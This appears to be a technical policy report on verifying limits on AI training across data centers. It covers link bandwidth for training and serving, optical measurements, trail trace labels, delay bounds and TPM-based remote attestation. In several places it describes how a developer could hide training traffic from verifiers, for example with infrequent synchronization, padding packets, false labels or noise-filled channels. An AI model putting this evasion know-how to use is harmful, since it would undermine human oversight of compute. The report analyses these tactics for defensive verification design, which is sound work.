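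Serving users doesn't require this. The weights no longer change, and the copy at A can answer a question without exchanging data with the copy at B. If users' requests cross the link at all, they cross as text, which is tiny by comparison. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a chip serving the model DeepSeek-R1 handles at most about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, at two bytes each. If site A had 30,000 chips working at that rate, their text would total 4.8 Gbit/s, less than 1% of one 800 Gbit/s wavelength.

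Scher and Thiergart compared the bandwidth needed to train and to serve Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, using groups of 128 chips with one copy of the model per group. Training required 131 GB/s in each direction per group, and serving required about 85 kB/s, a ratio of 1.5 million. They extrapolated the serving figure from a group of 16 chips because companies publish little about larger groups, but training would still need far more bandwidth even if that figure were off by a large factor.

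### The arithmetic for one large model

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a full set of gradients at two bytes per parameter is 1.34 TB, or 10.7 Tbit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider ten seconds a reasonable length for a training step. One exchange per step then requires about 1.07 Tbit/s each way. Their total of 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second is about twice as high because it adds what a server sends to what it receives. Lit capacity counts each direction separately, so it should be compared with the one-way rate.

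Two 800 Gbit/s wavelengths would therefore be enough. The exchange would use about 3% of the hypothetical A–B link's lit capacity of 32 Tbit/s.

This result ignores compression, packet overhead and lost data. It also assumes that each site adds up its own gradients first, so only one set crosses the link however many copies of the model the site holds. This assumption is realistic, as NVIDIA describes training software that combines gradients within each site, exchanges the totals between sites, and then distributes the result.

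The assumption that matters most is that the data flows evenly throughout the ten seconds while the chips continue computing. Real software can only partly do this, because the last corrections aren't ready until the step is nearly over. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes instead that the chips wait during the exchange, and allows the exchange 5% of the computing time. For DeepSeek-R1 that would be half a second, so the sites would need 21.5 Tbit/s, or 27 wavelengths. The same model, trained at nearly the same speed, could thus need 3% or 67% of the A–B link, depending on whether the chips compute or wait during the exchange.

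Epoch AI's own example is a hypothetical network that would connect 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each training step would take about five seconds, and links between neighboring sites would carry 6 Pbit/s. Spreading each exchange over the full five seconds would reduce the capacity needed to about 230 Tbit/s. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. At that price, a developer might well buy much more capacity than it needs so that expensive chips don't sit idle.

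A verifier who knows a link's lit capacity can calculate the minimum time it needs to exchange a given model's gradients. For DeepSeek-R1's uncompressed gradients, the A–B link needs at least about a third of a second. But the verifier can't tell from the capacity how large the model is, how long a training step takes, or how much of the exchange overlaps with computing.

### MIRI's test in a small cluster

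Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the difference between training and serving. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who co-wrote both the draft treaty and the 2024 report on verification, supervised the project. It used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a single 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. The training runs fine-tuned two fairly small models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B, across both servers, while other runs generated text, images and short videos for comparison.

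Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s in the main training runs. Text generation averaged about 10 kB/s, and image generation, the heaviest of the serving tasks, peaked at about 700 kB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 MB/s between servers, which would have prevented their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They also tried to evade detection by synchronizing the servers only once every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s were still easy to spot.

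None of this traffic crossed a long-haul link, and the proposed limit is far too low for one. A single 800 Gbit/s wavelength carries 100,000 times the limit, so any optical link that a large AI site is likely to buy would exceed it.

The experiment also distinguished the workloads by their traffic. The link's capacity was 100 Gbit/s throughout, so a carrier that attested only to lit capacity would have reported the same thing for training and serving.

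Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many weaknesses in their work. They call the prototype "trivially spoofable" because the prover controls the machines that do the measuring. A carrier's meter would address that, at least in services where the carrier counts traffic. Other problems would remain no matter who measured. Loading a model onto a server, a normal part of serving, exceeds the limit. The tests didn't cover reinforcement learning, scientific computing such as weather simulation, or methods that train only a small fraction of the weights. In the basic text test, the whole model ran on one server, whereas companies often spread a production model over dozens of chips in many servers.

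In April 2026, three months before this experiment, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would stop frontier training but permit legitimate high-performance computing. The experiment is a start, but it used only four chips, so it can't establish what a limit between two large sites should be.

### Tests over longer distances

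Training across long optical links works on real hardware. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, divided equally between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. Despite a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds, the two sites together reached over 96% of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips. NVIDIA doesn't give the link's capacity. Under the assumptions used above for DeepSeek-R1, exchanging the gradients over ten seconds would require 540 Gbit/s, which fits in one 800 Gbit/s wavelength.

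Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, used a smaller hardware testbed and reported its bandwidth. They spread 64 Huawei Ascend chips over three data center regions, connected by optical transport equipment with a total line rate of 3.2 Tbit/s over 120 km. They used pipeline parallelism, which splits the model's layers into groups, here eight, and places the groups at different sites. Each group passes its intermediate results to the next, and corrections later travel back along the same path. The testbed held only one copy of the model, so it had no gradients to average between copies.

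In a long pipeline, chips sit idle while they wait for data from another site. GeoPipe schedules some work earlier so that chips have something to compute in the meantime. Compared with a standard schedule, it reduced the share of idle time by up to 78.91%, although the average training step became only about 9.1% faster. Dai and colleagues also varied the bandwidth and found that each combination of model size and distance had a bandwidth that best balanced its cost against training speed.

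Pipeline traffic is calculated differently from gradient traffic. It depends on how many tokens the model processes per second and how many values it passes on for each token. Llama 3.1 405B passes on 16,384 two-byte values per token in each direction. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training processes about 2.6 million tokens per second, so splitting the model once between A and B would create about 0.68 Tbit/s of traffic each way. Exchanging the same model's gradients would take about 1.05 Tbit/s. The two methods need similar capacity in this case, so a carrier could not tell from capacity alone which one a developer was using.

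A carrier also couldn't tell from a link's capacity how many chips were involved. GeoPipe's links had a tenth of the A–B link's capacity but connected only 64 chips, or 50 Gbit/s per chip. With 30,000 chips at each end, the A–B link would have about 0.5 Gbit/s per chip.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem in *MatchRDMA*, and only in simulation. AI clusters usually move data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The sender can't get far ahead of the receiver's acknowledgments, and over 1,000 km each acknowledgment arrives at least 10 milliseconds after the data left. In MatchRDMA, the optical transport equipment near the sender sends acknowledgments early, but only as fast as the far end can handle. The simulated network joined two data centers by 16 links of 100 Gbit/s, at distances from 1 to 1,000 km.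 A benchmark program generated traffic with the same rhythm as training, but no model was trained.

MatchRDMA achieved up to 20 times the throughput of conventional RDMA. Much of that gain probably comes from its early acknowledgments, because an earlier scheme from the Japanese carrier NTT also uses them and also performed well over distance. This matters to a verifier because lit capacity may be far above what the training software can use. The 16 simulated links add up to 1.6 Tbit/s, the same as two 800 Gbit/s wavelengths. At full speed, they could exchange DeepSeek-R1's gradients in about seven seconds, but at a twentieth of that speed the exchange would take over two minutes. A carrier could therefore correctly attest to 1.6 Tbit/s between two sites that were unable to train together efficiently.

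MatchRDMA equipment reads packet headers and uses repeating patterns in the traffic to predict how fast data will flow. A carrier that ran it might recognize the recurring pattern of training traffic as well as the link's capacity, unless the customer had encrypted the packets first. So far, the design has been tested only in simulation.

### Other reasons to have a large link

A link with enough capacity for joint training may carry other traffic instead. Juniper's *Large Enterprises WAN Landscape in AI Era* (2025) lists raw data, saved copies of models, shared files and backups among the traffic that AI clusters send over long-distance networks. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes a network that connects data centers to the places where Meta hands traffic to outside carriers. Mauldin finds that AI demand can't be separated from the rest of international traffic, which includes video,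 social media and ordinary cloud services. He also reports that Google moves computing jobs to data centers where power and chips are available.

Even serving a model can require a fast link if a company splits the work on each request between sites. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes such a system, from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University. One site reads the user's prompt, which mainly takes computing power, and sends its intermediate results to another site, which writes the answer. Writing mainly takes fast memory. The intermediate results are much larger than the prompt itself. With 32 chips reading prompts and 64 handling the rest of the work, the paper calculates average traffic of 13 Gbit/s. That is about 1.6 GB/s, not far below the training traffic in MIRI's experiment and 1,600 times the limit MIRI proposed. For a site with 10,000 chips, the estimate is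 about 1.8 Tbit/s, more than it would take to exchange DeepSeek-R1's gradients in ten seconds. These are modeled estimates based on measured chip speeds, and they apply to newer model designs that produce less intermediate data. Older designs would need several times more capacity.

The direction of traffic might help distinguish joint training from split serving. Split serving sends most of its data one way, while joint training exchanges gradients in equal amounts both ways. But a carrier normally sells the same rate in each direction, so only counts of the traffic each way would show the difference.

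Capacity is more informative when it is extremely high. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 Pbit/s between pairs of regions in one AI cluster, at least 500 times the capacity of the A–B link. Backups are unlikely to explain a link of that size, since even A–B could move about 346 petabytes a day. A verifier could reasonably conclude that the owner wants the regions to work as one cluster, which is what Meta says. The verifier still couldn't conclude that the cluster was training a model on a given day, because the owner can also use it to serve users.

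### Joint training over a small link

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, needs much less link capacity than training that exchanges gradients at every step. One site can update the weights while another uses a recent copy to generate the attempts. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorHub* that the sites typically need to transfer new weights only every few minutes to tens of minutes. The TensorHub system, which ByteDance uses in its own training, sends one copy over the long link and lets the other machines at the receiving site copy from each other.

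Ye and colleagues mocked up a trillion-parameter model, with about 1.06 TB of weights, for a test inside one cluster. Sending those weights to another site every ten minutes would average 14 Gbit/s, less than 2% of an 800 Gbit/s wavelength. Their test between two data centers used 24 chips and a model with 9 billion parameters. In a 60-second training step, the first chips to receive new weights waited 2.5 seconds for them.

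A small link doesn't rule out joint training, because there are also pre-training methods that exchange far less data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* considers such training technically feasible at frontier scale.

### Which rules could use capacity evidence?

Evidence of a link's capacity suits rules about whether sites are connected, such as the networking clause in MIRI's draft treaty, because a verifier can apply them without inferring what the link is for.

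A regulator could also require developers to report any connection above, say, 1 Tbit/s between sites with at least 10,000 chips each. It could then compare these declarations with the carriers' attestations and investigate any differences. A declared link would mean only that the two sites' training records should be reviewed together, not that the developer had done anything wrong.

Link capacity is poorly suited to verifying a ban on training runs above a certain size. Two wavelengths between A and B are consistent with a forbidden run, a permitted run, split serving or a nightly backup. To tell these apart, the verifier would need records of what the chips did, or at least traffic measurements, perhaps from a tap at the boundary of each site.

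A cap on the capacity between sites would be the most demanding use. If an agreement allowed A and B only 10 Gbit/s in total, exchanging DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take about 18 minutes instead of ten seconds, a slowdown of more than 100 times that Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard as prohibitive. But the cap would also block Moonshot's form of split serving, even with fewer than 100 chips, while reinforcement learning with new weights every 15 minutes would barely fit under it.

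Ansari describes a proposal, which arose from a US government request for comment, to limit communication between chips to less than 1 GB/s outside an authorized group. The limit would have to apply to the whole site, because if it applied to each chip separately, 30,000 chips could together send 240 Tbit/s, over seven times what the A–B link carries.

Compliance with a cap would also depend on potential capacity. If the developer leased two fiber pairs and lit a single 10 Gbit/s channel, it would comply, but it could exceed the cap as soon as it installed faster transponders. With dark fiber, the carrier would probably not notice. The verifier would need either to measure the light continuously or to get the developer to agree to give up the spare strands.

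## How can optical equipment measure capacity and identify endpoints?

A transponder's settings give the exact data rate of its wavelength. Without access to the transponder, an instrument on the fiber can still count the wavelengths and put an upper limit on their combined data rate. Endpoints are harder to identify. Some transmission formats carry a label naming both ends, but the operator enters that label, and two common formats for data center links omit it. Measurements of length and delay can rule out some claimed endpoints, but they can't show which building a fiber enters.

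### The data rate of one wavelength

A transponder sends data by switching its light among a fixed set of states, billions of times a second. Each state, called a symbol, stands for several bits. Multiplying symbols per second by bits per symbol gives the gross data rate. Error correction and other overhead use part of that rate, and the rest carries the customer's data.

OIF's *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024) describes one 800 Gbit/s format in enough detail to calculate capacity. OIF, the Optical Internetworking Forum, is an industry group of more than 150 carriers, equipment makers and other companies. OIF (2026) describes a joint test of the format in which nine module vendors took part.

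An 800ZR transmitter sends 118.2 billion symbols per second. For each symbol, it sets each of two components of the light wave to one of four levels, which gives 16 combinations, or 4 bits. It does the same in a second polarization, with light that vibrates at right angles to the first, so each symbol carries 8 bits.

| Step | Gbit/s |
|---|---|
| 118.2 billion symbols per second × 8 bits | 945.6 |
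| Minus symbols that help the receiver lock on to the signal | 929.0 |
| Minus error-correction bits | 805.6 |
| Minus framing and Ethernet coding | 800.0 |

Error correction accounts for most of the difference. The transmitter adds 17 parity bits to every 111 bits of data, an overhead of 15.3%, and the receiver uses them to find and repair errors. Most of the symbols in the second row are pilots, which occupy every 64th position in the transmitted stream. Because their values are known in advance, the receiver can use them to track the phase of the light.

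The hypothetical A–B link is 700 km long, so it could not use 800ZR, which OIF designed for a single span of 80 to 120 km. It would need a more robust format. Cisco lists a reach of over 1,000 km for its 800G ZR+ modules, which can also run at 600 or 400 Gbit/s. Juniper Networks also lists lower settings for its 800G OpenZR+ modules, down to a single 400 Gbit/s Ethernet connection. A verifier who counted the modules in a building or on invoices would therefore learn only the maximum rate. To calculate lit capacity, the verifier also needs the settings in use on the date being checked.

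### What a spectrum monitor shows

Many line systems contain a spectrum monitor. A coupler diverts a few percent of the light from the fiber into a filter, which sweeps across the band while a detector records the power at each frequency. Each wavelength appears as a hump on a graph of these readings, so the operator can count the wavelengths and measure the frequency, width and power of each.

The width of a hump is useful because it roughly matches the symbol rate. A signal with 118 billion symbols per second occupies about 118 GHz, plus sloping edges, and so fits in a channel 150 GHz wide. OIF's channel plan for 800ZR has 32 such channels, which together take up 4.8 THz. The ceiling for one fiber pair with this equipment is therefore:

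32 channels × 800 Gbit/s = 25.6 Tbit/s each way

Each A–B pair has 20 of these channels lit, for 16 Tbit/s, so it is a little over 60% full.

Counting humps without measuring their width can make a capacity estimate wrong by a factor of two. The older 400ZR format carries 400 Gbit/s per wavelength, and OIF allows its channels to be 75 GHz apart. At that spacing, the same 4.8 THz holds 64 channels, which again total 25.6 Tbit/s. OIF also allows 100 GHz spacing, which reduces the total to 48 channels and 19.2 Tbit/s.

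Even an accurate measurement of a hump's width doesn't determine the data rate, because the monitor can't measure how many bits each symbol carries. A transponder sending 118 billion symbols per second would produce a hump of the same shape with 4 bits per symbol as with 8, but it would carry about 400 Gbit/s instead of 800. The 20 humps on an A–B pair could therefore carry 16 Tbit/s or 8 Tbit/s. To find out which, the verifier would need the transponder's settings or a receiver that can decode the signal.

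A future transponder could also exceed 800 Gbit/s in the same width, so the verifier may want a ceiling that doesn't depend on today's products. Shannon's theorem provides one. It limits the data rate of any signal with a given width and a given amount of noise. For light in two polarizations, the limit is:

C = 2 × B × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S)

B is the width and S is the ratio of signal power to noise power across that width. OIF requires 800ZR receivers to work with an optical signal-to-noise ratio (OSNR) as low as 27 dB, a figure that counts only the noise in a standard 12.5 GHz slice. The full 118.2 GHz contains more noise, so S is about 53 and the limit is 2 × 118.2 × log<sub>2</sub>(54), or about 1,360 Gbit/s. A verifier who measured this much noise could conclude that the wavelength carries at most 1.36 Tbit/s, whatever transponder the owner uses. This bound is safe but loose, since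 it is 70% above the actual rate, and it would be looser still on a short link with less noise.

Some humps may contain no data. Amplifiers work best under a steady load, so some operators fill empty channels with noise and replace it with real signals as they add transponders. A simple spectrum monitor may not distinguish this noise from real signals. If the owner of A–B filled the 12 spare channels on each pair with noise, the monitor would show 32 humps per pair, and the verifier would overestimate lit capacity by 60%. The verifier could also underestimate capacity if the monitor covers only the C-band and the owner has also lit the L-band.

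### Why traffic needs a packet counter

A coherent module transmits at its full rate even on an idle link, so a spectrum monitor can't measure traffic. The module's own bit count can't either, because it includes the bits sent between packets and so grows equally fast whether the link is busy or idle.

The 800ZR format allows a wavelength to be half empty. Its frame has eight slots of 100 Gbit/s each. If the owner connects only one 400 Gbit/s router port, the module still transmits the four unused slots and marks them as unoccupied. The line then runs at 800 Gbit/s, but only 400 Gbit/s is available for data. Whoever writes a rule about lit capacity would have to specify which figure it applies to.

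Measuring traffic requires counting packets, which routers and Ethernet switches do routinely by keeping a running total of the bytes in and out of every port. The difference between two readings, divided by the time between them, gives the average rate. If the totals for all of A's ports toward B rose by 187.5 TB in five minutes, the average was 5 Tbit/s.

Network operators commonly read traffic counters every five minutes, which is too infrequent to recognize training. Exchanging DeepSeek-R1's gradients over the A–B link takes at least a third of a second, and a training step might last ten seconds, so the traffic would come in short bursts with long pauses between them. A five-minute average would show only a steady 1.07 Tbit/s, which a backup could also produce. To see the bursts, the operator would have to read the counters several times a second. The owner could still hide the pattern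 by sending dummy packets during the pauses, since a byte counter can't distinguish useful data from padding.

### What a coherent module reports, and to whom

Modules from different manufacturers use a common method to exchange settings and readings with the router or switch they plug into. OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024) defines this method, which runs over a simple two-wire connection between the module and its host. A supplement, OIF's *Implementation Agreement for Coherent CMIS* (2025), usually called C-CMIS, adds readings specific to coherent optics. Together they cover:

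- **Format.** The host selects one of the formats that the module supports, such as 400ZR. The data rate follows from this choice.
- **Power.** The module measures how much light it sends and receives, both in total and on its own wavelength.
- **Signal quality.** This includes the OSNR, the number of bits that error correction repaired, and the number of frames it could not repair.
- **Effects of the fiber.** The module estimates how much the fiber has spread the signal (chromatic dispersion) and how its two polarizations have shifted against each other.
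- **Volume.** The module counts the bits and frames it has received, with the drawback described above.

The module updates its live readings every second and can give the average, minimum and maximum over an interval that the host chooses. Most of these readings are optional, so a verifier could not count on every module to provide them. Some are also rough. OIF's 800ZR agreement allows the received-power reading to be off by 4 dB in either direction, a factor of 2.5. That is accurate enough to show whether light is arriving, but not whether someone has diverted a few percent of it.

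The format is the most useful reading for establishing lit capacity because it provides information that the spectrum monitor can't. However, none of the readings above identifies the far end of the link.

The host router receives the data first, so whoever runs it controls the first copy. On dark fiber, that is the prover. OIF's *CMIS Interoperability Demo* (2025) shows that the host can pass the readings to a network controller through OpenConfig, a set of common data formats for network equipment, or through typed commands. The controller in the demonstration combined the readings with information from the line system.

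A carrier with its own instrument on the line could check some of the prover's figures. The same demonstration compared the OSNR reported by modules with a separate spectrum analyzer's reading, and OIF (2023) describes an earlier, similar test for 400ZR. The engineers made the comparison to check the modules' accuracy, but a verifier could use it to look for false reports. If the prover's log showed 20 wavelengths on a fiber pair and the analyzer detected 24, the prover would have to explain the other four, perhaps as noise that fills empty channels. The log should also match the analyzer's record of when each wavelength came on and at what frequency.

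Such a check would be weaker for readings that only the module can take, such as the number of corrected bits. The module's firmware produces these readings, and operators can replace the firmware, in some modules without interrupting the link. A verifier would need to know which firmware version was running, and would need a signature showing that nobody changed the readings afterwards.

### The trail trace identifier

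Carriers have long had a tool for checking that a signal comes from the right place. Optical transport equipment wraps data in frames with some space reserved for management information, and part of that space holds a label called the trail trace identifier. ITU's *5G Basics*, a collection of standards from the UN's telecommunications agency, defines it as a string of 64 bytes:

- bytes 1 to 15 name the source;
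- bytes 17 to 31 name the destination;
- bytes 32 to 63 are for the operator's own use;
- bytes 0 and 16 are always zero.

The label works as follows on a signal from A to B:

1. The operator enters a source such as "SITE-A-ROOM2-07" and a destination such as "SITE-B-ROOM1-12" in the equipment at A. At B, the operator enters the label that the receiver should expect.
2. The equipment at A puts one byte of the label in each frame, so the whole label takes 64 frames. It then starts again, and sends the label four times in every cycle of 256 frames.
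3. The receiver at B assembles the 64 bytes and compares them with the expected label.
4. If they differ, the receiver raises a "trace identifier mismatch" alarm. Unless the operator has turned off this response, it also sends a defect signal back toward A.

Suppose a technician at a switching site swaps two cables, so that A's signal arrives at data center C. The signal's label is the only sign of the mistake, since the light is strong and the frames are intact. The equipment at C is configured for a different label, so it raises an alarm within a fraction of a second.

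One signal can carry several of these labels. Walker's *Optical Transport Network (OTN) Tutorial* describes one for each section of the route, one for the whole path, and up to six for stretches in between, such as the part that belongs to one carrier. The labels could help in the earlier example, where carrier Y leased part of the route to carrier X and had no record of data center A. If Y ran transport equipment on its part, it could read the path label and find A's name there, but it could not read any label if it supplied only the fiber.

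The label does not protect against a dishonest operator. It is plain text without a key or signature, so anyone who controls the transmitter can enter any name. A developer could move the equipment from B to an undeclared building and keep the old label at both ends, and no alarm would sound because the labels would still match.

Labels could still be useful evidence, particularly old ones. Operators enter them for their own maintenance staff, who would waste time on every repair if the names were wrong. A log that predates any proposal to check the link is therefore more credible than a later one. A label that names a site the prover never declared would also be a good reason to ask questions.

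### Labels in 400ZR and 800ZR

ITU's optical transport standard, *G.709/Y.1331 (2020) Amd. 4* (2025), still defines the trail trace identifier. But the formats designed for modules that plug directly into routers have dropped much of the management information.

Neither 400ZR nor 800ZR has a trail trace identifier. Both borrow their frame structure from an ITU standard with more fields, and OIF kept those that the receiver needs to find the start of a frame, recover the Ethernet signal and report faults. The 800ZR frame has fields called "group ID" and "instance ID", but they can't distinguish one link from another, because OIF fixes the group ID at 1 and numbers the eight slots from 1 to 8 on every 800ZR link. In 400ZR, the corresponding fields are reserved.

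| Information in the frame | 400ZR | 800ZR |
|---|---|---|
| Source and destination label | No | No |
| Group number | Reserved | Always 1 |
| Which slots have a customer | Not applicable, one customer signal | Yes |
| Link faults and signal degradation | Yes | Yes |

A label could be restored using unused overhead in the frames. The patent application *ACCESS POINT IDENTIFIERS IN 400ZR AND 400ZR+ PROTOCOLS* (2022) proposes writing a trail trace identifier of 14 to 64 bytes into overhead that 400ZR doesn't use, so that a network can identify frames that otherwise carry no such label. OIF published the 800ZR agreement two years later without one, although each 800ZR frame has room for seven 64-byte labels in the 480 bytes of extended overhead that the transmitter fills with zeros. But a new field would help only if both modules supported it, and receivers built to the current agreement ignore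 those bytes.

Whether a longer link carries a trail trace identifier probably depends on its mode. Optical Connections (2024) reports that the 800 Gbit/s specification from OpenROADM, another industry group, has modes optimized for Ethernet as well as the traditional transport modes. The Ethernet modes run at the same symbol rate but replace the transport overhead with additional coding that improves performance. The trail trace identifier is part of that overhead, so these modes probably lack it. A spectrum monitor could not show which kind of mode a link used, because the symbol rate is the same.

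If the optical frame has no label, the routers may still have a record of the far end. Many routers use the Link Layer Discovery Protocol to exchange names and port numbers with their neighbors. A's router would then list the name of B's router, which is also text that the owner chose.

### Measuring length with reflected light

An optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR) can measure a fiber from one end, without equipment at the other. It sends a short pulse of light into the fiber. The glass scatters a tiny part of the pulse back from every point along the way, and connectors and breaks reflect more. Light takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer in each direction, so an echo that returns after 400 microseconds came from 40 km away. The OTDR plots the returning light against distance as a curve that slopes gently downward, with a step at each splice or bend that loses light, a spike at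 most connectors, and a drop into noise at the end of the fiber.

Operators can run this test on a fiber in use. *What is Fiber Monitoring?*, by the test equipment manufacturer VIAVI, gives 1,625 and 1,650 nanometers as the usual wavelengths, since they lie outside the range that carries data. The test can miss a splice or connector just beyond a strong reflection, because the detector needs time to recover. These blind spots are most likely where there are many connectors, such as near a building's entrance, so a verifier could miss a hidden junction there.

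Amplifiers are the larger obstacle on a long route. They normally contain parts that let light through in only one direction, so echoes from beyond an amplifier can't return. VIAVI says that test light can also disturb the amplifiers and other active equipment, and that operators often filter it out or send it around them through a separate cable. From A, an ordinary OTDR would therefore map only the route to the first hut, about 80 km away.

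To cover the whole A–B route, the operator would need nine traces, one for each span between A, the eight huts and B. Even a full set leaves gaps inside the huts, where one trace may end at a connector on the patch panel and the next may start at another connector on the same panel. Neither trace proves that a cable joins the two connectors. Someone could connect the incoming fiber to a different route without changing any of the nine traces.

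An OTDR is better at detecting changes within a span. A verifier could ask the carrier for a new trace and compare it with the one from the handover test. If the original trace showed the last span ending at 61.3 km and the new one showed a connector there with another 20 km of fiber beyond it, someone has extended the link past the building in the carrier's records. On leased strands, the carrier would have to arrange the new test with the customer.

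The chromatic dispersion reading from a coherent module gives a second, rougher estimate of length. Dispersion accumulates along the fiber, and amplifiers don't reset it. Ordinary fiber adds about 17 picoseconds per nanometer (ps/nm) per kilometer, so the receiver at B should report about 11,900 ps/nm. C-CMIS lets modules on long links report dispersion in steps of 20 ps/nm, or little more than a kilometer of fiber.

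That precision is misleading because the result depends on the type of fiber. Some long-distance cables contain fiber with only about a quarter as much dispersion, so 11,900 ps/nm could mean nearly 3,000 km. If a device along the route converted the signal to electronic form and sent it out again, the reading would cover only the fiber after the last such device. A carrier whose construction records showed the fiber type could use them with the module's reading to check the length of the whole route. But the reading would come from the prover's equipment, so the verifier would still have to decide whether to trust it.

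### What delay can prove

Delay is harder to understate than to overstate, because nobody can send a signal faster than light. To measure it, the verifier places one device at A and another at the supposed endpoint. The device at A sends a random number, the other device returns an answer that depends on it, and the device at A measures the round-trip time. The number has to be random so that nobody can predict it and send the right answer before the number arrives.

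At 5 microseconds per kilometer, a signal takes at least 7 milliseconds to travel from A to B and back. Each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km of ordinary fiber between the two devices, so a reply after 7.2 milliseconds shows that the far device is at most 720 km away.

Anyone can add delay with a buffer or a spool of fiber, so an answer after 7.2 milliseconds does not show that the device is 700 km away. A device 50 km from A could answer after the same delay. The test can expose a claim that an endpoint is nearer than it is, or show that an answer came back too soon to have traveled to a distant site. If a developer said that a link ended in the next town, an answer after 1 millisecond would place the far device within 100 km and support the claim. An answer after 7 milliseconds would be suspicious but not conclusive, because slow equipment could also cause the delay.

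On real routes, the bound may be much larger than the actual distance. NVIDIA's training run between Chicago and Ashburn had a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds, although the two sites are only about 1,000 km apart. The cable route was probably much longer than a straight line, and the equipment added some delay. From the delay alone, a verifier in Chicago could conclude only that the other site was within 2,100 km, a range that includes both Denver and Miami.

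Delay also cannot identify a specific building. Two data centers 1 km apart differ by 10 microseconds in round-trip time, and the unknown delay of switches and error correction can easily be larger. Measuring from several cities would narrow down the area, but the area would still contain many buildings. To identify the right one, an inspector would have to see the device there and make sure that nobody could move it.

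Hollow-core fiber loosens the bound because light travels almost 50% faster through its channel of air or gas than through solid glass. Microsoft bought Lumenisity, a maker of such fiber, in 2022, so a verifier can't rule out hollow-core fiber on an AI link. To be safe, the verifier has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which allows 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100.

This can change the outcome of a test. Suppose B is 600 km from A in a straight line, and the device that is supposed to be at B answers after 5 milliseconds. With ordinary fiber, the answer could have come from at most 500 km away, so the verifier could conclude that the device is not at B. With hollow-core fiber, the limit rises to 750 km, so the device could be at B. In the Chicago example, the limit would rise from 2,100 to 3,150 km, far enough to include Seattle and Los Angeles.

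### The measurements compared

The last column matters most to a verifier, since several of these assumptions depend on the honesty of the prover.

| Measurement | Who can take it | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitor | The operator of the line system, or anyone with a tap on the fiber | Number and width of the channels, and a ceiling on lit capacity | The monitor covers every band in use, and the channels contain data rather than noise |
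| Module settings and readings (CMIS, C-CMIS) | The operator of the router or switch that holds the module | Exact line rate and signal quality | The module and its host report truthfully, and the list of modules is complete |
| Packet counter | The operator of a router or Ethernet switch on the link | Traffic in each direction | The counters cover every port, and the packets are not padding |
| Trail trace identifier | The operator of equipment that reads the transport frames | The names that the sending operator entered for the two ends | The format includes a label, and the operator entered it honestly |
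| OTDR | Anyone with access to the end of a span | Length of that span, and the position of splices, connectors and breaks | There is no amplifier in between, and the huts connect the spans as recorded |
| Chromatic dispersion | The operator of the receiving module | Approximate length of the route, including amplified spans | The type of fiber is known, and nothing along the route compensates for dispersion or regenerates the signal |
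| Round-trip delay | Anyone with a trusted device at each end | The greatest possible distance between the devices | The answering device is really at the link's endpoint, and the bound allows for hollow-core fiber |

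## How could a measurement be signed so that a distant verifier can check it?

A measuring device can sign its readings with a secret key that its owner can't extract. A verifier on another continent who also knows which firmware the device runs can check a reading without trusting the people who passed it on. Published standards cover the firmware check for routers and switches, and an identity check for plug-in optical modules. They don't include a signed record of lit capacity, so someone would have to define one. A signature can't show which building the device is in or where its fiber leads.

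To sign a record, the device computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that is typically 32 bytes long. It then uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. If someone changes "40 wavelengths" to "38" in transit, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

A measurement with a valid signature can still be false or out of date. Someone may have copied the signing key, resent an old record, or changed the firmware so that the device signs false figures. Remote attestation is a set of methods for detecting these problems from a distance.

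### Remote attestation, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject called RATS, for Remote ATtestation procedureS. The group's general architecture is RFC 9334. (An RFC is a numbered IETF document.) Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, apply it to network equipment in RFC 9683. If a verifier wanted to check a router at the invented data center A, the roles would be:

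- **Attester:** the router.
- **Verifier:** the system that checks the router's evidence.
- **Relying party:** whoever acts on the result, such as a regulator.
- **Endorser:** whoever vouches for the router's keys, normally its manufacturer.
- **Reference value provider:** whoever publishes the hashes of genuine software, normally the manufacturer again.

A regulator could be both verifier and relying party, or it could leave the technical check to a laboratory and receive only the result. Operators might prefer the second arrangement because the regulator would not see the list of installed software versions, which can help an attacker find known weaknesses.

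The procedure relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that generates keys internally and never releases the private ones. It works as follows:

1. **Preparation.** The manufacturer sets up two keys in the router's TPM, one for identity and one for attestation. Each has a certificate with the router's serial number. The manufacturer also publishes signed hashes of each software release.
2. **Startup.** Each program hashes the next one before starting it, and sometimes hashes security settings too. The TPM combines each hash with a running total, and the router keeps a log of what it hashed.
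3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a random number, which can be up to 32 bytes long.
4. **Signed record.** The TPM signs the running totals together with the random number. The result is called a quote, and the router sends it with the log.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the random number, recomputes the totals from the log, and compares the logged hashes with the manufacturer's.
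6. **Result.** If any check fails, or the answer arrives too late, the verifier should not trust the router.

The running total in step 2 follows a simple rule:

new total = hash(old total, hash of the next program)

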